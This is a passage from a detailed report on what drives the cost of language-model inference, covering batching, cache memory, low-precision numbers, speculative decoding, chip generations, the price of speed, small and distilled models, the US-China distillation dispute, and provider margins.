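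Most of those tokens are input tokens, which cost less to process than output tokens. The test requests have about 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, so a provider that charged only for output would need 59 cents per million output tokens to cover the same cost. Companies that rent chips also pay more than owners. A B200 that costs $1.73 an hour to own rented for $3.50 to $14.00 an hour in July 2026, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026). If the chips are idle half the time, each token costs twice as much.

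### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

For each token, a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The chip also has to read the parameters from memory, but only once per pass through the model, however many tokens the pass covers.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a model of serving costs from these two limits. One example is Mistral Large 2, which uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token. They take up 244 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can read 3.3 terabytes a second and do about a thousand trillion operations a second. Reading the parameters once therefore takes 74 milliseconds of chip time, and the arithmetic for one token takes a quarter of a millisecond. (The model needs at least four H100s, but sharing the work doesn't change the total.)

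The model processes a 5,000-token prompt in one pass, a stage engineers call prefill. The arithmetic takes 1.2 seconds and reading the parameters still takes 74 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed. Writing the answer, or decode, needs a new pass for each token. With one user, the arithmetic units would be busy about 0.3% of the time and otherwise waiting for memory.

Erdil estimates that providers use three to five times as much of their arithmetic capacity when reading short prompts as when writing answers. This roughly matches the fivefold gap between input and output prices on current flagship models.

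### Sharing the cost of a pass

Serving many users in the same pass, known as batching, spreads the cost of reading the parameters. If memory reads and arithmetic overlap, the chip time for each output token is

chip-seconds per token = max( *pN* / *bB* , 2*N* / *C* )

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *B* is the memory speed in bytes per second and *C* is the number of operations per second. Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows. The two terms are equal when *b* = *pC* / 2*B*, which is about 300 requests for an H100 using 16-bit parameters. Larger batches make every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

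The gain ends much sooner when requests are long, because the chip also has to read stored context. The model keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, which avoids recalculating them at each step. Users share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of it to generate that user's next token. Mistral Large 2's cache takes up 360 kilobytes per token of context, so for a request with 100,000 tokens of context, the chip has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token.

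The table combines these figures with Erdil's price of $2 per chip-hour. Real costs would be higher because the calculations use the theoretical top speeds for memory and arithmetic.

| Requests in the batch | Cost per million output tokens, short context | With 100,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41.08 | $47.14 |
| 7 | $5.87 | $11.93 |
| 11 | $3.73 | $9.79 |
| 100 | $0.41 | $6.47 |
| 300 | $0.14 | $6.20 |
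| 1,000 | $0.14 | $6.10 |

With long contexts, the cost can't fall below the $6.06 needed to read one user's cache. In batches of about seven or more requests, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters. Memory capacity also limits the batch size. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, enough for the parameters and only 11 of these requests. A batch of 300 would need about 140 chips.

Measured costs flatten in the same way. On GB200 chips, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 98.9 cents per million tokens with about 41 simultaneous requests, 8.5 cents with about 1,800 and 5.7 cents with about 9,900. The last increase in requests was more than fivefold but cut the cost by only a third.

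### Serving techniques

**Lower-precision numbers.** Many providers store parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces memory traffic and lets recent chips do arithmetic faster. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits, $0.37 at 8 and $0.23 at 4, and each reduction in precision also makes it generate text faster. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that GB300 chips produced up to 65 times as many tokens as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300s used 4-bit numbers. The move from 8 to 4 bits seems to have raised output by about half, close to Erdil's prediction. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was very slightly lower at 4 bits, but those problems are too easy for current models to reveal much loss of accuracy.

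Simple serving software reserves enough cache memory for the longest text a request might reach, and much of it stays empty. A paged cache allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows. If the software would have reserved space for 100,000 tokens for each request and the average request uses 10,000, paging lets the same memory hold ten times as many requests.

Model designers can also shrink the cache itself. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version that takes about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral Large 2's figure, but needs about four times as much arithmetic in that part of the model. Erdil's model predicts that long contexts are therefore roughly six times cheaper to serve at low speeds. Kimi K3 goes further by keeping a fixed-size summary in about three quarters of its attention layers, the parts of the model that draw on earlier text. Memory use still grows with the length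 of the text, though, because serving software has to save copies of that summary at intervals for later requests to reuse, as SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains.

**Prefix caching.** Cached input is cheap because the provider can skip the reading stage when a request begins with text it has already stored. Agents gain the most from this. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed 393 recorded coding sessions on several kinds of chip. On a server with B300 chips handling 384 sessions at once, 92% of the input was already cached, almost all of it in the chips' own memory. A server with B200 chips had room for half as many cached tokens and handled 196 sessions. There, 73% of the input was cached in the chips' memory and nearly 20% in the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower.

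Losing the cache lowers throughput. One way of dividing the work for another model, MiniMax M3, sent returning sessions to chips that did not hold their cache. This setup reused only 29% of the input, although 96% was reusable, and processed 40% fewer tokens than a simpler arrangement at a similar load.

Reuse also makes an agent's average token cheap to serve. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.1 cents per million tokens on GB300 chips in agent sessions, about a sixth of the 6.5 cents for single requests. The typical agent request had 88,000 input tokens, most of them cached, and only 413 output tokens. Costs per token can therefore be compared only within one kind of workload.

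In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that token with one of its own. The acceptance rule gives every possible output the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each token with probability *α* and the draft has *γ* tokens, a pass yields an average of (1 − *α*^*γ*) / (1 − *α*) tokens. With a four-token draft and 80% acceptance, that is 2.95 tokens per pass instead of one. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models.

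Some newer models draft their own tokens using extra components added in training. For DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues report that this cut the cost in one setup from 25.1 to 5.7 cents per million tokens. At 150 tokens per second for each user, it cut the cost from $2.35 to 11 cents. The second saving is larger because, without drafting, the chips could reach that speed only with very small batches. Drafting helps less in large batches, since the chips have little spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts.

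GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 use sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the cache for each new token. If Mistral Large 2 could read only a tenth of its cache this way, the $6.06 floor in the table would fall to $0.61. Choosing which parts to read offsets some of the saving. One serving program for GLM-5.1 uses one chip in eight to select text in the attention layers and the other seven for the main calculation.

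**Separate chips for prompts and answers.** When the same chips process prompts and generate answers, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Many providers therefore use one group of chips for prompts and another for answers, and adjust the size of each group to the workload. The prompt chips have to send their cache to the answer chips, which is about 500 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt to DeepSeek R1. Patel and colleagues found that separation increased the number of tokens per chip at almost every speed on Nvidia's chips, but only at low speeds on AMD's MI355X. AMD's software handled several of these techniques well individually but poorly in combination.

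Serving software can improve quickly while the chips stay the same. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis compared the latest costs of running several open-weight models with costs on the same kinds of chip 30 to 60 days earlier. Costs fell by between 21% and 81% in ten of the eleven comparisons and rose by 7% in the other. Most of these models were recent, and such gains eventually stop. In early 2026, results for DeepSeek R1 on a single server of H200 chips had not changed in four months, because the software was already close to the hardware's limit.

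### Chip generations

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares Nvidia's H100 with the GB200, from the company's next generation. Both use 8-bit numbers, and the costs are per million tokens, counting input and output together.

| Tokens per second for each user | H100 | GB200 | H100 cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
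| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

A GB200 costs 59% more per hour than an H100, so the saving comes entirely from higher output. Much of the higher output is due to the connections between chips. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and serving it efficiently means spreading it over many chips. Fast links join 72 chips in a GB200 rack but only eight in an H100 server. When giving each user 100 tokens per second, the H100 system could handle about 16 requests at once, while the GB200 system could handle about 333.

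These ratios may overstate the newer chip's advantage. When some chips read prompts and others write responses, SemiAnalysis calculates the cost using only one group of chips, which can make such systems look cheaper than they are. Developers also put less effort into tuning software for old hardware. The gain also depends on the model. Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, which is small enough to run on a few chips, suggest that each generation from the V100 to the H100 raised speed by only about 25% at a given cost per token.

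On an agent workload with Qwen3.5, the B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*. The B300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit ones, so part of this gain comes from lower precision.

At very high speeds, the large racks lose their advantage because batches become too small to use them fully. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user as $1.41 per million tokens on eight-chip B300 servers, $2.10 on GB300 racks and $5.92 on GB200 racks.

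*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) reported that engineering samples of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next system, delivered five times as much output per dollar as the GB200 on DeepSeek R1. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises costs up to 35 times lower than the GB300's on an agent workload. Nvidia published that figure before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it, and it is the largest gain across all speeds, so the fivefold figure is a safer guide to what a typical provider would save.

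### The price of speed

A provider can speed up answers by putting fewer requests in each batch or by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. Both raise the cost per token because each chip-hour produces fewer tokens.

Adding chips also stops increasing speed after a point. In Erdil's model, the chips have to combine their results about four times in each layer of the network. Each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting the calculation that goes with it takes another 4. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token. Without speculative decoding, the delays alone would keep the speed below 290 tokens per second with any number of chips. Larger groups of chips also take longer to exchange results, so beyond a certain number, adding chips slows the answer down.

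In Erdil's model, an efficient setup for the larger Llama 3.1 405B uses eight H100s to serve 58 requests at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens per second, which takes 48 chips working on a single request and would cost about $219 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour. No provider would choose that setup, but it shows how steeply costs rise near the maximum speed.

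SemiAnalysis measured a gentler part of the curve, using DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit numbers on GB300 chips:

| Tokens per second for each user | Simultaneous requests | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | about 690 | $0.052 |
| 167 | about 181 | $0.135 |
| 240 | about 23 | $0.667 |

Making each answer two and a half times as fast raised the cost 13-fold. Providers charge premiums of a similar size. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode with Claude Opus 4.6 that was about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues showed that smaller batches on the same chips could explain the extra speed, though some users guessed that it came from new hardware. OpenAI's fastest mode for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times its standard rate.

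Some customers have good reason to pay for speed. Patel and colleagues give the example of agents whose work uses a $3.3 million rack of chips. If the agents ran 2.5 times slower, the same work would need 2.5 times as many racks, at an extra cost of nearly $5 million. Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 made sense if a token's value to customers rose with roughly the cube of its speed. By that rule, tokens that arrive 2.5 times as fast would be worth about 16 times as much, though the rule comes from fitting a simple model to a few providers' prices.

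### Specialised chips and single-user software

Ordinary graphics chips fall well short of their theoretical speed when they serve one user. An eight-chip B200 server can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, and GLM-5 at 8 bits requires it to read about 42 gigabytes of parameters for each token, so memory speed alone would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. But standard software runs the model as thousands of small programs, and starting and stopping them takes up much of the time.

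TileRT, a serving program that compiles the whole writing stage into one continuous program, reached 340 tokens per second with long prompts and 494 with short ones, compared with previous bests of 181 and 256 on InferenceX. At SemiAnalysis' hourly chip costs, the long-prompt result costs about $3.00 per million tokens. A conventional GB300 setup that gave each user 154 tokens per second costs $2.67, so TileRT more than doubled the speed for about 12% more money. However, it serves only one request at a time on each server, and its developers have to rework it for every new model design. Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for premium high-speed services.

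Groq and Cerebras design their chips for speed. They keep the model in memory on the chip, which is much faster than the separate memory that graphics chips use but holds far less. Groq's chip can read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100, but holds only about 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B at 8 bits would need more than 300 of them. Delays between the chips cancel much of the speed advantage, and in 2024 Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia hardware. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would still fill 19 of them even at 4 bits.

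Specialised chips offer speeds that few others can match. OpenAI has used Cerebras hardware to serve a coding model at 1,000 tokens per second, according to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*. The main commercial weakness of these chips may be inflexibility. A provider with graphics chips can move them between cheap and fast services from hour to hour, but one that buys specialised chips has to predict how many customers will pay for speed.

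### Time to a finished answer

For a fixed model, speed at a given cost has risen substantially. DeepSeek R1 runs at 54 tokens per second on H100s for about 59 cents per million tokens. On GB300s with 4-bit numbers, SemiAnalysis lists 240 tokens per second for 67 cents, which is more than four times the speed for 13% more money.

The time to a finished answer also depends on the number of tokens and on the wait for the first one:

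total time = time to first token + output tokens / tokens per second

GPT-5.2 needed less than an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same FrontierMath score, so at the same number of tokens per second it would have finished writing in less than an eighth of the time, without any improvement in the chips. The wait for the first token matters more for agents, whose outputs are often short. At 100 tokens per second, the typical 413-token output in the AgentX sessions takes about four seconds to write, so a five-second wait for the first token more than doubles the total time.

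Longer reasoning can cancel these gains in speed. A 500-token answer takes five seconds to write at 100 tokens per second. If the model first writes 4,000 reasoning tokens, the user waits 45 seconds, and the provider would have to generate text nine times as fast to bring the wait back to five seconds. Epoch AI found that, among the models with the best combinations of accuracy and running time, a model with half the error rate typically took two to six times as long to run. Buyers who always move to the most accurate model may therefore wait as long as before, or longer, although those who need only last year's accuracy can get answers sooner.

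## Smaller models, distillation and shorter reasoning

Better chips and serving software make a given model cheaper to run. Developers can also reach the same score with less computation, by making the model smaller or its answers shorter. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, where the active parameters are the ones it uses for that token. The arithmetic in an answer is therefore roughly

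operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model that uses 70 billion parameters needs 140 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a model with 7 billion parameters gives an equally good answer of the same length, it needs 14 trillion, a saving of 90%. The saving disappears if the smaller model has to write 10,000 tokens to produce an equally good answer.

The models needed to reach a given level of ability have become much smaller. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while the Llama model that Appenzeller found to match its MMLU score three years later has 3 billion, so it does about 1/58 as much arithmetic per token. Its price was 1/1,000 of GPT-3's, so other factors account for the remaining price drop of about 17-fold.

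### Training a small model for longer

A developer with a fixed training budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs and concluded that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule covers only the cost of training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers who expect heavy use often use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version.

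Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when the extra training pays for itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes two, so over a model's lifetime

total operations = 6*ND* + 2*NS*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *S* the number of tokens the model processes for users. If a large model (*N*₁, *D*₁) and a small one (*N*₂, *D*₂) are equally good, their totals are equal when

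*S* = 3(*N*₂*D*₂ − *N*₁*D*₁) / (*N*₁ − *N*₂)

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 1.7 × 10²² operations overall, or 17%. The smaller model saves 12 billion operations per token served, or 2.4 × 10²² in all, so its longer training must use an extra 0.7 × 10²². At 12 billion operations saved per token, the smaller model breaks even after about 580 billion tokens. The table extends the example to other volumes.

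| Tokens served | 13 billion parameters (10²² operations) | 7 billion parameters (10²² operations) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.5 | −15% |
| 580 billion | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0% |
| 2 trillion | 10.0 | 8.3 | 17% |
| 10 trillion | 30.8 | 19.5 | 37% |

A model that handles 2 billion tokens a day would break even in about ten months. Measured in dollars, it would probably break even sooner, because chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating answers than during training, which makes each operation more expensive. But the developer has to guess demand before training starts.

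The calculation also uses the Chinchilla formula well outside the range of the original experiments. To check the formula there, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. Quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1,000 for larger ones, though more slowly than the formula predicts. The 7-billion-parameter model might therefore need more training than the table shows.

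Repeated attempts strengthen the case for small models. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the computation a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included this trade-off in a formula fitted to 106 models. The formula favours much smaller models, trained on much more text, than the Chinchilla rule does. They then trained such models and confirmed that these did better for the same budget. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, whereas a buyer would need a way to recognise the right one.

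### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted curves linking parameter count to benchmark scores, then used the curves to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match any other model. A model's capability density is this estimate divided by its actual parameter count. MiniCPM-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2024, had a density of about 3, so it performed like a reference model with about 12 billion parameters. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1.

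Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks, the highest density (capability per parameter) doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study, covering 51 models up to April 2025, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year.

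Developers achieved much of this gain by spending more on longer training. Xiao and colleagues attribute it largely to more and better training text. They measure density against reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer who trains on 15 trillion can raise a model's density without any new technique. The estimate also depends on public benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into training data, and does not account for how many reasoning tokens a model uses.

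The trend disappears on a test of obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 1,400 questions on subjects such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. If the densing law held for such facts, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

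Li explains that a model can compress a skill, such as arithmetic, but has to store unrelated facts one by one. Even if the possible dates are narrowed to about five centuries, storing the exact founding year takes about nine bits, and experiments suggest that a parameter holds two to four bits. Benjamin and Lawrence, who re-ran an earlier version of the analysis for an online forum, flagged 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and rejected Li's estimates of the size of closed models. But the flat trend held in every check they made. They think it limits the densing law but doesn't refute it, because the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

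A small new model that matches a large old one at mathematics or coding will therefore probably store fewer obscure facts. The buyer can supply the missing facts in the prompt, but then has to pay for the extra input.

### Using part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model can store a lot of knowledge without using every parameter for every token. Many of its layers contain separate blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, it does 80 billion operations per token, compared with 1.2 trillion for a dense model of the same size, which uses all of its parameters.

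The provider still needs enough memory for all 600 billion parameters. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read nearly the whole model on each pass. A dense model needs a batch of about 300 requests to make full use of an H100. This model would need about 4,500, because the chips have to read 15 times as many parameters as each token uses. The design therefore suits large providers, which can fill big batches and spread them over many linked chips.

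Li's results fit the idea that the unused experts still hold knowledge. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in factual scores, and active parameter count explained 41%.

Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight dense and mixture-of-experts models on GPQA Diamond. Dense models were the cheapest way to get low scores, but none scored much above 60%. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the cost-performance frontier at higher scores. Dense models may be cheaper at the low end because an expert has to be a certain size to be useful, so dividing up a small model gains little, and routing tokens between experts adds overhead. The comparison is descriptive and does not show how much of the mixture-of-experts models' advantage comes from their design, because they were often newer and may have had better training data and methods.

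### Rewarding shorter answers

Developers can also train a model to use fewer reasoning tokens. In reinforcement learning, a simple way is to give one point for a correct answer and subtract a penalty for length. With a penalty of 0.05 points per thousand tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.90 and one of 8,000 tokens scores 0.60, so training favours the shorter one. The penalty has to stay small. At 0.15 points per thousand tokens, the correct 8,000-token answer scores −0.20 while a wrong answer of 500 tokens scores −0.075, so the model would learn to give short wrong answers to problems that need long reasoning.

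Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The drop from 43 million to 5 million tokens for the same FrontierMath score suggests how large the savings can be, although the two models compared differ in many other ways.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that larger models solved harder problems but did not give systematically shorter answers. It suggests that current training may reward correctness without rewarding brevity. If so, developers could still cut costs by training models to give shorter answers.

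Models also seem to be getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing out the steps. Epoch AI notes that this could shorten reasoning further but may require larger models. Halving the number of tokens saves no arithmetic if the model needs twice as many active parameters.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a strong model called the teacher produces training material for another model, the student. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now mostly use the word for a simpler method, in which the student learns to predict text the teacher wrote. This method requires only access to the teacher's API.

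The developer first collects prompts and has the teacher answer them, preferably with its reasoning. The developer then removes wrong or poor answers and trains the student on the rest. In a 2024 project described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated them with GPT-4o mini to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, which reported the story, that the attraction is reusing the result of one expensive query many times.

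In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert says such a dataset usually has around a million prompts. If the teacher wrote 5,000 tokens for each, the dataset would have 5 billion tokens and cost $200,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. After training on it, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning to get close to the best open-weight models. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and developers have sometimes got better results from a smaller one.

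Evidence on how much distillation saves is mixed. Google distilled the 9-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from the 27-billion version. The 9-billion model does a third as much arithmetic per token as its teacher, and Xiao and colleagues found that it had a higher capability density. The 2-billion model had a lower density than its teacher, and so did three models that developers made from Llama 3.1 8B by removing parts of it and distilling.

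A student with a lower density than its teacher can still be good value. For example, a student with a quarter of the teacher's parameters and 80% of its density performs like a model a fifth of the teacher's effective size, at about a quarter of the cost. Xiao and colleagues suspect the developers did not train the small models for long enough. These models all date from 2024, so they provide little evidence about students trained on long reasoning traces.

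Distilled models may also do disproportionately well on benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects. If so, part of the measured fall in costs would not carry over to other work. Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that distillation can make models more alike and less able to handle complex or unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI also thinks that models below some size, which it does not specify, probably cannot be good general agents. That would limit how far shrinking models can lower the cost of agent work.

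### The dispute over Chinese models

Distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but call these campaigns the core of the companies' AI development.

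China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

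The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The same official said Washington believes it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outside researchers lean towards the second view. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers frontier models' output very useful for starting to train a student model to reason, but doubts that losing access to it would slow Chinese laboratories much. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, which now contributes a larger share of a model's final performance.

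Billions of tokens would be enough for the million-prompt dataset that Lambert describes but are a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model, so the volume of data does not settle the argument. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is also misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Buying 5 billion tokens at current flagship prices would add only about 4% to that figure. The omission matters much more if the data saved DeepSeek from doing expensive research, but the advisory does not estimate that saving.

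Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it cannot have been used to train the original R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kaliaperumal dates Fable 5's release to July 1, 2026, and K3's to July 16, and Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The agencies may have unpublished evidence. The conflicting dates do not show that the campaigns never happened, but they weaken the claim that distillation explains most of these models' progress.

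A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American data, but neither government has published one. Blocking Chinese access to American models would not end distillation, because strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers too, as Lambert notes.

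## Competition, margins and the share of each factor in the decline

Better chips, serving software and models lower prices by making inference cheaper to provide, but prices also fall when providers accept thinner margins. Estimating how much each factor contributed therefore requires some idea of how far API prices are above costs and whether that gap has narrowed.

### Which cost to compare with the price

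The cost of serving one more request depends on how busy the provider is. If it has idle chips, the cost is little more than the electricity. If every chip is busy, it has to rent more at the current price. The average cost of serving a request is higher because it includes the hours when chips are idle, and the full average cost also includes research, training, staff and serving free users.

The table uses invented figures for a provider with $100 of revenue. Each row adds to the costs in the row above.

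| Costs included | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time for paid requests | $15 | 85% |
| Idle chips and free users | $30 | 70% |
| Training and research | $75 | 25% |
| Staff, sales and everything else | $110 | −10% |

This provider keeps 85 cents of each dollar that customers pay for requests, yet it loses money overall. It would lose more if it turned those customers away. An overall loss therefore doesn't prove that a company sells tokens for less than they cost to serve.

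Competition can push prices down towards the cost of serving in the short run, but in the long run prices also have to cover training. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. At that rate, a company that stopped training would soon lose most of its sales.

### Open-weight hosts and DeepSeek's disclosure

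Open-weight models provide one way to estimate serving costs, because competition between hosts should keep the lowest price close to cost. In an online post that preceded their paper, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noted that prices for the same open-weight model varied considerably. The model's developer often charged much more than independent hosts, possibly because buyers trusted it to run the model properly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used the lowest price for each model, but acknowledged that many hosts set their prices for fast service, which costs more to provide.

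DeepSeek published more direct evidence in March 2025. Its service had used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, over 24 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $87,072. They processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At the list prices of DeepSeek's R1 model, these tokens would have earned $562,027, a margin of 85%.

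DeepSeek called the margin theoretical because it charged less for its other main model, gave discounts at night and earned nothing from people who used its website and app. But less than a sixth of the theoretical revenue would have covered the cost of the chips. The calculation leaves out the costs of training, research and staff.

R1's input price was 55 cents per million tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du argues that o1's premium came from market power, because no company could have sold reasoning profitably at 55 cents if it were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's figures support the claim that R1's price covered its serving cost, but they are weaker evidence about o1, which may have been a much larger model.

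### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. The table shows amounts per $100 of revenue, calculated from the figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based partly on that filing, and the totals in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

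| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $48 | $58 |
| All other operating expenses | $44 | $45 |
| Operating profit or loss | $8 | −$3 |

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure includes training and research, so its margin on serving customers in the third quarter was probably well above the 42% of revenue left after all compute. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* that SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%. If so, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion of its $5.6 billion in second-quarter compute costs on serving customers, and the rest on training and other uses.

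The 85% is SemiAnalysis' estimate under its own definition, and it matches DeepSeek's figure only by coincidence. Comparisons are also harder because Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces at the full price the customer pays, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read*. Suppose a cloud company keeps $20 of a $100 sale and serving the customer costs $15. The seller's margin is 85% if it records $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a selling expense, but 81% if it records only $80.

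SemiAnalysis also put Anthropic's incremental gross margin, the share it keeps of each additional dollar of revenue, at about 90%. The share is much lower when total compute spending is subtracted. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute spending by $2.2 billion, leaving 68 cents of each additional dollar. From the second to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, leaving 20 cents.

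Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, which the company blames more on expensive computing capacity than on price cuts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. If the short-term capacity cost at least 52% more than long-term capacity would have, the extra expense could account for the whole fall. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue, according to Nolan. Adding that back would raise the ratio only to $1.78, so price cuts explain about a sixth of the decline.

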